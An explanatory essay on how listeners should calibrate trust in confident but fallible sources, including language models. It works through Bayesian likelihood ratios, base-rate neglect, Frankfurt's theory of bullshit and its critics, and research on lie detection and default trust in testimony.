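# How People Calibrate Trust in Sources That Sound Sure but Are Often Wrong

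## The problem of a source that always sounds sure

People get many of their beliefs from others, some of whom sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong. One example is a friend who answers every question immediately and in the same tone, whether it is about the city museum's Monday opening or the year of a treaty. About 70% of his answers are true. That is better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, so he is worth asking, but three in ten of his answers are false, and a listener can't tell which ones from his voice. Listeners have the same difficulty deciding how far to believe pundits, bluffing colleagues and language models, which are systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

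Philosophers call the friend's answers *testimony*, meaning that a source tells someone something is so, as a reason to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the word for any case in which one person tells something to another, not just for statements in court. The friend's *reliability* is the share of his claims, of a given kind, that are true. The kind matters because he may be right 90% of the time about football and 50% about medicine, and a single figure of 70% would mislead on both. His *expressed confidence* is how sure he sounds or says he is, whatever the reason.

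A *calibrated source* is one whose expressed confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely are true. The friend is not calibrated, because he talks as if he were always right. Adding "I'm 70% sure" to everything he says would make him calibrated, but a listener who already knew his record would learn nothing new. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of assigning 60% confidence to every answer when 60% of the answers are correct. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors, because they lack *discrimination*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

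Suppose a second friend is also right 70% of the time, but she says "definitely" with half her answers and "I think" with the other half. Her "definitely" answers are right 90% of the time, and her "I think" answers are right 50% of the time. Out of 100 answers, both friends get 30 wrong. A listener who looks up only the 50 answers she hedged will catch 25 of her 30 errors. Looking up 50 of the first friend's answers at random will catch about 15 of his.

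Moderate discrimination helps less than one might expect, though. Yona and colleagues simulated a question-answering system with a 25% error rate and well-calibrated confidence scores. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with the source's actual reliability. A listener can fail to achieve it by trusting too much or too little. Believing all of the first friend's 100 answers means accepting 30 false ones, while ignoring him means missing 70 true ones. In the debate that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, Elizabeth Fricker and Jennifer Lackey warn against gullibility, and their opponents can answer that it is also a vice to be too sceptical of a report when there is no positive reason to doubt it.

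If a source is right 70% of the time and a listener can't tell which answers are right, believing 70 out of 100 answers and rejecting the other 30 is worse than believing them all. About 21 of the accepted answers will be false and about 21 of the rejected ones will be true, which makes about 42 mistakes instead of 30. Trusting such a source correctly means holding each answer with about 70% confidence, unless the listener knows something else about the question. People seem to have trouble both setting the right level of confidence in a machine and telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers from models that are now old, and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

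### How far one answer should move a belief

The proviso about what else is known does a lot of work, and there is a formula for it. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable it is that the source would make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form in these terms, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003):

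posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener held before the source spoke, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener should hold afterwards. In medicine, the ratio of posterior to prior odds has long gone by other names. For a diagnostic test, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

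The friend says the museum opens on Mondays. If it does, he had a 70% chance of saying so, and if it doesn't, a 30% chance, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. A listener with no idea either way starts at even odds, moves to odds of 7/3, and should now be 70% confident that the museum opens on Mondays. The listener's confidence matches the friend's reliability only when the listener starts at even odds.

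Now suppose that nine in ten museums in this city close on Mondays. The listener starts with a 10% chance that the museum is open, or odds of 1/9. Multiplying by 7/3 gives odds of 7/27, a probability of about 21%. The friend's word has roughly doubled the listener's confidence, but the museum is still probably closed. Out of 100 museums, ten open on Mondays, and he will say that seven of those are open. Ninety close, and he will say that 27 of those are open too. In total, he will confidently say that 34 museums are open and be right about seven of them.

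Most people do not reason this way unaided. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, discuss a problem in which a cab flees an accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identifies the cab as Blue, and the court's tests in the same conditions show that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds of Blue are 15/85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the posterior odds are 12/17, a probability of 41%, and the cab was more likely Green. Yet across many subjects and several versions of the problem, the typical answer was 80%, the witness's reliability alone. When the question omitted the witness, almost all subjects answered 15%, which suggests that people can use the proportion of cabs but tend to ignore it when they have testimony about the particular case.

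Expertise does not always protect people from error. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1978 study that asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely it was that a patient who tested positive for a disease had it. The disease had a prevalence of one in a thousand, and the test had a 5% false positive rate. Almost half answered 95%. Only 11 of the 60 gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every real case.

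The median answer fell to 60%, closer to the correct one, when Tversky and Kahneman described the two cab companies as equal in size but attributed 85% of the *accidents* to Green cabs. They suggest that this version points to a cause, reckless Green drivers, whereas the number of cabs on the road doesn't seem to bear on which one hit someone. The formula treats both versions the same way. A listener therefore needs to take into account how often such claims are true, even when that rate explains nothing.

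### Unreliable and uninformative

Listeners who confuse a source's reliability with its likelihood ratio will discard useful sources and keep useless ones. Suppose a liar is right only 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whether the true answer is yes or no. He says "yes" 10% of the time when the answer is yes and 90% of the time when it is no, so his "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Hearing it should lower a listener's confidence that the answer is yes from 50% to 10%. A listener who knows how often he is wrong can reverse his answers and be right 90% of the time.

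If 90% of deliveries arrive on time, a colleague who says that every delivery will be on time is right 90% of the time, but no one learns anything from him. He would have said the same about a late delivery, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his prediction doesn't change the odds. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, a speaker who doesn't care whether his words are true, can be almost as uninformative while sounding much better informed.

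When the friend with the 70% record speaks, the listener hears both his answer, which has a ratio of 7/3, and the certainty in his voice. That certainty has a ratio of 1, because he sounds just as sure when he is wrong as when he is right. It should add nothing to what his record already supports, but such people are hard to judge because it feels as though it does.

Whether a record is poor also depends on how many answers were possible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed this in the early nineteenth century in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, using the example of a witness who reports which number was drawn from an urn and tells the truth four times in ten. If the urn held two numbers, his report lowers the probability of the number he names from 50% to 40%. If it held three, any witness who is truthful more than a third of the time raises that probability, so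 his report counts in the number's favour. Similarly, if the liar moves from yes-or-no questions to questions with ten equally likely answers, and his errors are spread evenly, a record of 10% is no better or worse than guessing. Reversing his answers no longer helps, because they are uninformative.

### Where the errors fall

The last example assumed that the errors spread evenly, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the question is which of ten cities hosted a certain congress, and the listener thinks each equally likely. The friend says Paris. Over 1,000 such questions, Paris is the right answer to 100, and he says Paris for 70 of them. On the other 900, he is wrong 270 times. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong cities, 30 of them are Paris. He therefore says Paris 100 times and is right 70 times. The likelihood ratio is 21, and his answer raises the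 probability of Paris from 10% to 70%.

But suppose he says Paris whenever he doesn't know. Then all 270 of his errors about congresses held elsewhere are answers of Paris, so he says Paris 340 times and is right 70 times. His answer raises the probability of Paris from 10% to about 21%, the same figure as for the museum, because the ten-way question has become a two-way one between Paris and everywhere else. He is still right 70% of the time overall, but his other answers are now right about 95% of the time (assuming that his mistakes scatter when the congress really was in Paris). A listener who knows about the habit can almost trust him when he says Lisbon, but should check when he says Paris.

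Laplace had already described a problem with this structure. An urn holds a thousand numbers, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the announcement is 90% likely to be true. A lie could have named any of 998 other numbers, so a lie is as unlikely to name 79 as the draw is to produce it, and the two cancel. Laplace then gave the witness a stake in number 79, enough that he would name it in one lie out of nine. The probability that the announcement is true drops from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace also allowed that the stake might make the witness more likely to report 79 when it really was drawn, but even then the probability cannot exceed 10/121, about 8%.

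He also replaced the numbers with 999 black balls and one white, and had the witness report the white one. A witness lying about a black ball can now only say it was white. The probability that the report is true is therefore 9/1008, under 1%, even though drawing the white ball is just as improbable as drawing number 79. So a claim's improbability is not by itself evidence against the person making it. McGrew (2025) reaches a compatible result in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*: a claim that is improbable only because it is specific, like the winning ticket in a fair lottery, does not reduce the witness's credibility. She adds that even when credibility does suffer, the testimony can still substantially confirm what it asserts. In the museum example, a mild case of this, the report is probably false but still doubles the probability of what it asserts.

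A source can be biased toward one answer even when there are only two options. A friend who likes to say yes might say it 90% of the time when yes is right and 50% of the time when no is right. On a balanced set of questions, he also scores 70%. His "yes" raises an undecided listener's confidence in yes from 50% to about 64%, while his "no" raises confidence in no from 50% to about 83%, because he says "no" against his own inclination.

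### What the listener has to find out

These calculations assumed the listener knew that the friend was right 70% of the time. Usually the listener doesn't know this, and then a single answer changes both how likely the claim seems and how reliable the friend seems. Suppose the listener thinks the friend is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be guessing and right 50% of the time, which averages out to 70%. The friend then makes a yes-or-no claim that the listener had given a 10% chance of being true. That chance rises to 21%, exactly as before, but the chance that the friend is right 90% of the time falls from 50% to about 26%, because a well-informed person would be unlikely to make a claim the listener thinks is probably false. This seems reasonable, but it means that a listener whose starting opinion was badly wrong will lose trust in the people who could have corrected it.

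So listeners have to estimate the likelihood ratio from what they can observe. They need to work out what kind of source they are dealing with, since liars, people who make honest mistakes and people indifferent to the truth give wrong answers in different cases. Until they know much about the speaker, they need a default, either to believe claims until something counts against them or to wait for reasons first. The speaker's confidence may or may not carry information, and the surest way to find out is to check the record of past answers. Listeners can also consider how plausible the claim is, how well it is explained, and whether other sources confirm or contradict it. Checking takes time, so they must decide when it is worth the trouble and when to leave the question open. People developed these habits for dealing with one another, and anyone who asks a language model a question has to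 work out which of them still work.

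## Telling bullshit from lies and honest mistakes

A friend who answers about 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly could have got that score in several ways. He might be honest but misremember 30 of the answers. He might know all 100 and lie about the 30 where a lie suits him. Or he might know only 40 and make up the other 60, of which about half will be right by luck. A listener would want to treat these three people differently. The listener can safely believe the liar when he has nothing to gain by lying. With the man who makes answers up, the listener has to work out which 40 he knows, and he won't help because he wants to seem to know all 100.

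Philosophers call his made-up answers *bullshit*, and their discussion of it starts with Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986), which became a short book in 2005. Frankfurt begins by saying that most people are "rather confident of their ability to recognize bullshit", which he thinks is one reason so few had studied it.

### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt starts with *humbug*, a word close in meaning to *bullshit*, which the philosopher Max Black defined as a deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes that falls short of lying. Frankfurt applies this definition to a Fourth of July orator who declares that the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, made a new beginning for mankind. The orator isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make his audience believe something about American history that he thinks is false. He doesn't much care what they believe about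 history, as long as they think he is a patriot. Black's definition fits this speaker well, and Frankfurt agrees that bullshitters stop short of lying and misrepresent themselves, but he thinks Black was wrong about what they misrepresent.

Frankfurt uses a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein to distinguish bullshit from lies and mistakes. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied, in disgust, that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects that it didn't happen quite like this, and he finds the reaction absurdly intolerant if it did. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a mistake, even a careless one. She had given a description more specific than anything she knew, without considering whether it was accurate. Frankfurt takes this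 "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth but lets his listeners assume that he is telling them what he believes. In a bull session, by contrast, friends talk about religion, politics or sex and try out opinions to hear how they sound. Everybody knows that nobody is committed to what they say, so nobody is deceiving anyone. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still a counterfeit because of how it was made. Bullshit can therefore be true, and a listener who checks one claim and finds it correct has not yet learned whether the speaker knew it.

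A liar has to think he knows the truth, because otherwise he couldn't set out to say something false. To be believed, he also has to fit his falsehood to the facts around it. Someone who falsely claims to have spent Tuesday in Lisbon must avoid contradicting what his listener knows about that day. A bullshitter has no particular falsehood to protect, so he can make up the surrounding details too. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth, but the liar is trying to lead the listener away from it, while the bullshitter chooses what to say without regard to it.

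Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", mainly because of its effect on the speaker. A liar keeps track of the facts to depart from them, so he could go back to telling the truth, but someone who spends years saying whatever suits him may lose the habit of looking at the facts at all. Frankfurt also observes that people tend to shrug at bullshit but feel violated by a lie, and he leaves the reader to work out why. He offers no evidence on whether listeners pick up more false beliefs from bullshitters than from liars.

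### Rival definitions

Most of Frankfurt's critics give examples of what looks like bullshit from a speaker who does care about the truth. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was thinking of academic writing, especially by followers of the French Marxist Louis Althusser. Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, quotes him as saying that some of their theses could be read as either true but uninteresting or interesting but obviously false. A reader who didn't separate the two readings came away thinking the thesis was both interesting and true. Cohen thought that at least some of these writers were honest, so he looked for the fault in the text. The bullshit that interested him is obscure and cannot be made clear without becoming something other than what the writer said.

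His test is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes more or less plausible. If it doesn't, the reader has not grasped any claim. His other kinds of bullshit include clear sentences that nobody could have grounds for, such as the remark that everyone now spends much more time thinking about sex than people did a hundred years ago.

Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, objects that only outright nonsense passes the negation test. He also reports Frankfurt's reply that many of Cohen's examples can be put clearly and then turn out to be trite. Frankfurt's account stands either way, because Cohen himself decided that Frankfurt was describing an activity while he was describing a kind of text. But Cohen also described an honest reader who believes a piece of bullshit and repeats it. A listener who relies on her sincerity will still be misled.

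Thomas Carson's counterexample is harder for Frankfurt to accommodate. An interviewer asks a politician who opposes abortion whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that then protected abortion rights. In the answer that Cova quotes, she calls the Court a venerable institution, says that many factors matter, and promises to choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She hasn't answered the question, but she cares about saying only true things because she doesn't want to be caught in a falsehood on television.

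Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis tried to repair Frankfurt's definition by saying that a bullshitter doesn't care whether her answer to the question under discussion is true or false. Cova responds with the example of Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones. Bob is tired of people asking how he is, so he says "fine" without thinking about it. The repaired definition makes Bob a bullshitter, which sounds wrong. Frankfurt can still keep his remark that the bullshitter's one indispensable characteristic is misrepresenting what he is up to. The politician does this by presenting as an answer something she designed not to be one.

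Voters can still learn something from her evasion. Suppose that 80% of candidates who oppose the ruling would dodge the question, but only 20% of those who support it would. Then dodging has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a voter who started at even odds should be 80% confident that she opposes it.

Cova's examples of bullshit come from menus and CVs. A restaurant offers a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which is fish and potatoes. A student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet describes himself as responsible for data management, integration and integrity in a professor's laboratory. Both writers stay close to the facts. The restaurant would not use that name for venison, and an experienced diner can work out what will arrive. Cova therefore defines bullshit as a claim that seems to make an interesting contribution but that a minimally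 competent person would find much less interesting on closer inspection.

One could defend Frankfurt by pointing out that the menu's author cares about the truth only to avoid angry customers. Cova answers that, by this reasoning, a scientist who wants a Nobel Prize more than the truth would also be a bullshitter, even if he checks his results scrupulously because only true ones will win it. This is a good answer, but Cova recognises that his own definition excludes some bullshitters whom Frankfurt's includes. A fake expert might memorise a few facts that anyone trained in the field would know and recite them to outsiders. He is bullshitting them, but because what he says is true and new to them, it isn't bullshit on Cova's definition. Checking his facts would leave a listener worse off if finding them correct persuaded the listener to trust his next answer.

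Briciu focuses on how a speaker handles evidence rather than on his attitude to truth. He concludes that bullshitting is speaking carelessly with respect to one's evidence, whether or not one realises it. In an example he takes from Stokke, Lisa is looking forward to a fishing trip with friends and exclaims that the fishing at the lake is outstanding, though she has no idea what it is like. In another, a man lectures across the United States on a system for beating casinos. He has studied for years and sincerely believes in the system, but it is full of silly errors. How much evidence is enough depends on the subject. A reliable newspaper is enough for a claim about a squabble between two political parties, but not for a scientific hypothesis.

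This definition covers Frankfurt's cases too, since a person who doesn't care whether a claim is true won't care about the evidence for it either. But it blurs the line between bullshit and honest mistakes, because the casino lecturer has simply made a very large mistake. Cova raises another objection to definitions based on poor inquiry, using the example of John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. After one programme, John tells people that homeopathy can cure cancer. If he had watched a different programme, he would have told them that it doesn't work. It would be odd to call that second claim bullshit, even though he would have taken no more care over it than over the first.

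Frankfurt's distinction between failing to get things right and not trying is therefore worth keeping. The casino lecturer would presumably want to hear about his errors, while a bluffer would want to change the subject. Still, Briciu's question is easier for a listener to answer. Lisa's friends can't easily tell whether she cares about the truth, but they can ask whether she has ever fished there.

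Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, uses speakers' intentions to distinguish two kinds of bullshit in Frankfurt's account. In the first, speakers are not mainly trying to be believed. For example, a man who criticises a health agency's "Diffie-Hellman analysis" of case numbers, using a cryptography term that means nothing there, only wants to impress or intimidate his audience. In the second, speakers want to be believed but have no opinion about whether what they say is true. Easwaran's example is a party supporter who likes the party's health policy and assures a voter worried about housing costs that the party's plans will lower them, without any idea whether they will. This account preserves Frankfurt's contrast with lying and separates two things he did not distinguish: not caring whether a claim is true and not caring whether the audience believes it.

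### What a listener can infer

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who is obsessed with convincing people that he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. When this friend says he slept for three hours, a listener who knows about his habit learns that he slept for more than three. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about how long he slept. A listener can learn from a lie if they know how it relates to the truth.

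Easwaran describes a chess player who warns his opponent about threats to rattle them. If he warned only about pieces that posed no threat, the opponent would learn to ignore whatever he mentioned. His warnings may work best if he gives them without any belief about whether the piece is dangerous, because then the opponent has no pattern to learn.

Landes's other case is set in front of Monet's *Haystacks* at the Art Institute in Chicago. He is bored by the paintings and embarrassed about it, so to sound engaged he remarks that the village in the background depicts stasis and change at once. His companion studies the village for a few minutes and decides that he is right. Then he confesses that he was bullshitting. She would now have no reason to believe the remark if she had only taken his word for it, but she can still rely on what she saw for herself.

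Landes describes such things as within a person's *epistemic reach*, meaning that she could find them out herself with enough motivation, time and effort. The painting is within reach, but another person's sleep last Tuesday is not. A bluffer's remark is useful as a suggestion about where to look, if the listener can look. Landes makes this argument with language models in mind, since he considers them bullshitters too.

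He goes too far, though, in holding that a listener can infer nothing from bullshit itself. The claim holds for the man who doesn't know how long he slept, because Landes stipulates that the man's answer is unconnected to the facts. But a speaker who is indifferent to the truth can still say things that are connected to it. Frankfurt allows that the bullshitter pays attention to the facts insofar as they help him get away with what he says, and someone who wants to get away with something will usually pick an answer that sounds plausible.

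Suppose a listener asks which of two foreign towns is larger. The bluffer doesn't know, but he has heard of one of them, so he names it. Larger towns are in the news more often, so this method might give him the right answer 65% of the time. If the listener has heard of neither town, his answer has a likelihood ratio of 65/35 and should raise her confidence from 50% to 65%, nearly as much as an answer from the friend with the 70% record would. A listener who recognised the same town and would have made the same guess learns nothing. A plausible bluff is therefore useful mainly to people who know less than the bluffer, who are also the least able to notice that he is bluffing. The bluff will also be wrong when the truth is surprising, for example when the town he has heard of is a small place famous for a battle.

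People can also learn from bullshit if the information in it comes from a reliable source. A California law of 1986 requires businesses to post a warning if their premises contain certain chemicals above levels that raise the risk of cancer by one in 100,000. Many owners put up the sign only to comply, with no opinion about the danger, and Easwaran classes such signs as bullshit. For decades they hung in petrol stations, restaurants and Disneyland, and people often ignored them. Since 2018 the signs have had to name the chemical, so a tenant can tell a building whose fireplaces sometimes give off too much carbon monoxide from one whose floors emit formaldehyde. The owner may still not care whether the warning is true, but the information comes from a state agency that does. Similarly, someone who repeats a good newspaper's reports just to seem well informed can be worth listening to if he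 repeats them accurately.

### When people bullshit, and how listeners respond

Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require someone to talk about things he doesn't know. The psychologist John Petrocelli tested this in two experiments. *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale* (Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, 2020) reports that participants wrote about a given topic and were told that either an expert or a non-expert would evaluate their writing. The first experiment also examined the effects of how much people knew and how obliged they felt to give an opinion, according to Discover's *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*. In *Antecedents of bullshitting* (2018), Petrocelli concluded that people bullshit when they feel obliged to talk about something they know little about and when they expect others to let it pass, and that they do it less when it looks hard to get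 away with.

A listener can influence both conditions. Pressing someone for an opinion he doesn't have tends to produce bullshit, so it helps to make "I don't know" an acceptable answer. Mentioning that one plans to look the answer up should also help. These steps only make bullshit less likely, and a listener can't use the experiments to identify which particular answer someone made up.

To measure how often people bullshit, Littrell and colleagues wrote a 12-item questionnaire that describes bullshitting in tempting situations without using the word. Participants rate how often they do what each item describes, from "never" to "all the time". Based on the answers of 361 people, the items fell into two groups. Eight concern *persuasive* bullshitting, which people do to impress others or win their acceptance, and four concern *evasive* bullshitting, the kind Carson's politician used.

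*You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)* (Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, 2021) describes three further studies with 826 participants. People who reported persuasive bullshitting more often were also more likely to fall for misleading information. *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that this included fake news and nonsense that sounded scientific or profound. The association remained after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and thinking style. Evasive bullshitters were much better at telling real profundity from the superficial kind, according to the University of Waterloo's *Research shows that people who BS are more likely to fall for BS*.

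These results count against the idea that practice at bullshitting makes people good at detecting it, but the questionnaire records only what people admit to. The researchers also didn't measure how good anyone was at bullshitting, as Young points out in an account of the research for the British Psychological Society. People who bullshit well may still be good at detecting it in others.

Petrocelli has since tested, with Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran, whether bullshit damages listeners' beliefs more than lies do. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes their three experiments. In the first, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them true, that supposedly came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. The students trusted the average person most, then the bullshitter, then the liar. This order is reasonable, since a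 bullshitter will sometimes be right by accident, while a liar is trying to say something false.

The second experiment did reveal an error. It used the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. First, 293 students read 66 statements, some of them twice, and rated how interesting they were. Later they judged the truth of 88 statements, some old and some new. A warning before the first reading reduced the effect, whether students were told that the author had included lies or that the author had written with no regard for the truth. A warning that came only afterwards helped the students who were told about lies, but those told about the disregard for truth went on rating the repeated false statements as true.

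Students may have produced this result because they expected fewer falsehoods from a bullshitter than from a liar. In the third experiment, with 318 students, the researchers tested this by telling one group that exactly half the statements were false, another that half were lies, and another that half were bullshit. They found the same pattern. But bullshit can be true, so students told that half the statements were bullshit may still have expected fewer than half to be false.

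Petrocelli cautions that his participants were reacting to a label and never saw anyone bullshit, and that the statements were neutral trivia. In the second experiment, the supposed liar was also told to include some *obvious* lies, which may have encouraged students to go back and look for them. But an earlier study of his had a similar result. Participants read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, those who had heard he was a bullshitter liked the pizza more. Someone who learns only afterward that a confident talker was bluffing may therefore have to review what he said and deliberately return to what they thought before he spoke.

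## Whether to believe by default or ask for reasons first

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener may believe a speaker simply because nothing counts against him, or whether she needs a reason to trust him. Someone who has been fooled by a confident bluffer might decide to require a reason every time, but would find this hard to keep up. People ask strangers the time, follow a passer-by's directions and take a new colleague's word for his own name, usually knowing nothing about any of them.

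Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, defended trust by default. He thought people have a disposition to tell the truth and a matching one "to confide in the veracity of others" (quoted in Michaelian, 2010, *In defence of gullibility*). C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are two modern defenders of this view. Burge compares testimony with sight and memory. A woman who sees a red book on a table may believe it is there without first proving that her eyes work. Burge thinks she may likewise accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) reads Burge as saying that only reasons available to her count and that she has no duty to look for others.

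David Hume took the opposite view, that testimony deserves belief only because experience has shown that people's reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker also asks for reasons, but reasons to trust the particular speaker. In practice the two policies often agree, since neither allows a listener to believe a salesman she has good reason to think is lying. They differ when a stranger on a railway platform says that the next train goes to Leeds and she has no particular reason to trust or doubt him.

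### Fricker's case against default trust

One argument for default trust is that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, and they couldn't do so without a right to assume that speakers are trustworthy, because they usually can't confirm it for themselves. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that people learn from others but holds that they can confirm a speaker's trustworthiness.

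She replies that a listener needs only a reason to trust one speaker about one claim, not proof that testimony in general is reliable. Nobody could prove that from scratch, because children learn to speak, and form their picture of the world, by believing adults. People who are wrong about many things are still right about whether they have a headache, and people who are usually accurate can be less so about something that upsets them.

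Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A speaker is competent about a claim if he would not sincerely make it unless it were true. A listener may assume he is sincere as long as she watches for signs of deceit and sees none. Fricker thinks this works because few people hide insincerity well, so it often shows in their manner. Incompetence is harder to see. A listener may assume competence on subjects that nearly everyone gets right, such as where they work or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, she needs to know something about this speaker's abilities or circumstances before she believes him. By this standard, she could believe the friend with the 70% record when he says where he works, but not when he gives the date of a treaty.

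Fricker distinguishes this from default trust, even though the listener still believes a stranger who seems normal. Her listener is always *monitoring* the speaker, so she would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. She doesn't have to vet him as a security service would, and most of the monitoring is unconscious. Afterwards she may only be able to say that he seemed perfectly normal. Someone with a right to trust by default would not have to monitor him at all. Fricker considers that gullible, because false statements are quite common. She argues that if a significant share of the things of some kind lack a property, it is irrational to infer that one of them has it just because it is of that kind.

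### How well people spot lies

Psychologists have often tested whether people can tell when someone is lying. In a typical experiment, students watch short video clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is telling the truth. Guessing would score 50% on average. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges and found an average score of 54%. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

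Experience and acquaintance seem to make little difference to how well people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo, quoted by Herbert, say that scores stay within a few points of 50% for professionals, for people who have known the speaker a long time, and for lies with high stakes. They later looked for individuals with a talent for spotting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best score was about 75%, no higher than the best score guessing would have produced.

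One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, but the research that Michaelian reviews found no connection between lying and looking away or fidgeting. Liars tend to speak in a higher voice and give fewer details, but these differences are small and vary from person to person. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A speaker who sounds sure may therefore seem honest as well as knowledgeable.

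Relying on such judgements can produce far more errors than believing everything. Suppose that 95 of the 100 statements a listener hears are true. If she believes them all, she makes five errors. If she instead relies on judgements that are right 54% of the time for truths and lies alike, she makes 46 errors, nearly all of them truths she has rejected. A judgement that a statement is a lie has a likelihood ratio of only 54/46, so it raises the chance that the statement is false from 5% to about 5.8%. Bond and DePaulo's separate figures for truths and lies give about 40 errors and a chance of about 6.0%.

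Believing a falsehood is worse than rejecting a truth, though, and Michaelian's main comparison counts only the beliefs a listener ends up with. With the separate figures, the listener would accept about 61 of the 100 statements, and about 96% of those would be true, compared with 95% if she believed everything. Monitoring would keep her from believing about two falsehoods and about 37 truths. Monitoring would do no better at giving her true beliefs among habitual liars. If only 10% of the statements were true, about 11% of those she accepted would be true.

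Michaelian therefore agrees with Fricker that a listener who trusts blindly would often believe a lie, but he thinks the same is true of a listener who monitors. Whether either forms mostly true beliefs depends on how honest the people around them are. He is more hopeful about listeners discovering lies later. In a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, people described how they had discovered lies. About 52% of the cases involved information from other people and 31% involved physical evidence. The liar's behaviour played a part in about 11% and was enough by itself in about 2%. People detected fewer than 15% of the lies at the time they were told. The study couldn't include lies that nobody discovered, and Michaelian acknowledges that it has serious limitations. But it suggests that listeners do better by staying open to later evidence than by studying the speaker's behaviour, at least when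 they will meet the speaker again or hear more about him.

### Whether honest company makes monitoring unnecessary

Herbert argues that *reliabilists*, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, have no reason to require listeners to monitor speakers. Liars risk resentment and the loss of their reputation, and many would feel guilty even if nobody found out. Herbert infers that most people tell the truth most of the time, so believing what they say is already a reliable process. He compares this to drawing from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones. A blindfolded person will usually draw a red marble without inspecting each one first.

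He finds support in an earlier experiment by Levine and colleagues, who edited recordings of students into sequences in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the statements were honest. People told truths from lies more accurately as the share of honest statements rose. But so would a person who believed every statement without watching the recordings, who would score 75% on the last sequence.

A reliabilist could reply that monitoring is still necessary if it makes listeners even slightly more accurate. Herbert answers that if knowledge required the most reliable method available, then once spectacles that worked better than human eyes went on sale, people without them would no longer know what they saw. Similarly, people with a calculator in their pocket could no longer know anything by mental arithmetic. He concludes that a method only has to be reliable enough, and that anyone who still thinks monitoring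 is necessary must defend it on other grounds, for example as a requirement of rationality.

Herbert's argument is persuasive for the stranger on the platform, but less so for the friend who always sounds sure, because it is mainly about honesty and the friend may sincerely believe the 30 answers he gets wrong. An average can also hide large differences between speakers. Participants in one study that Michaelian cites reported telling one or two lies a day on average, but a later study suggests that a few people lie often and many hardly ever do. A listener would therefore want to know which kind of speaker she is hearing. The social pressure that Herbert describes is also probably weaker for bullshit, which people tolerate more readily than lies.

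### What listeners use besides a speaker's manner

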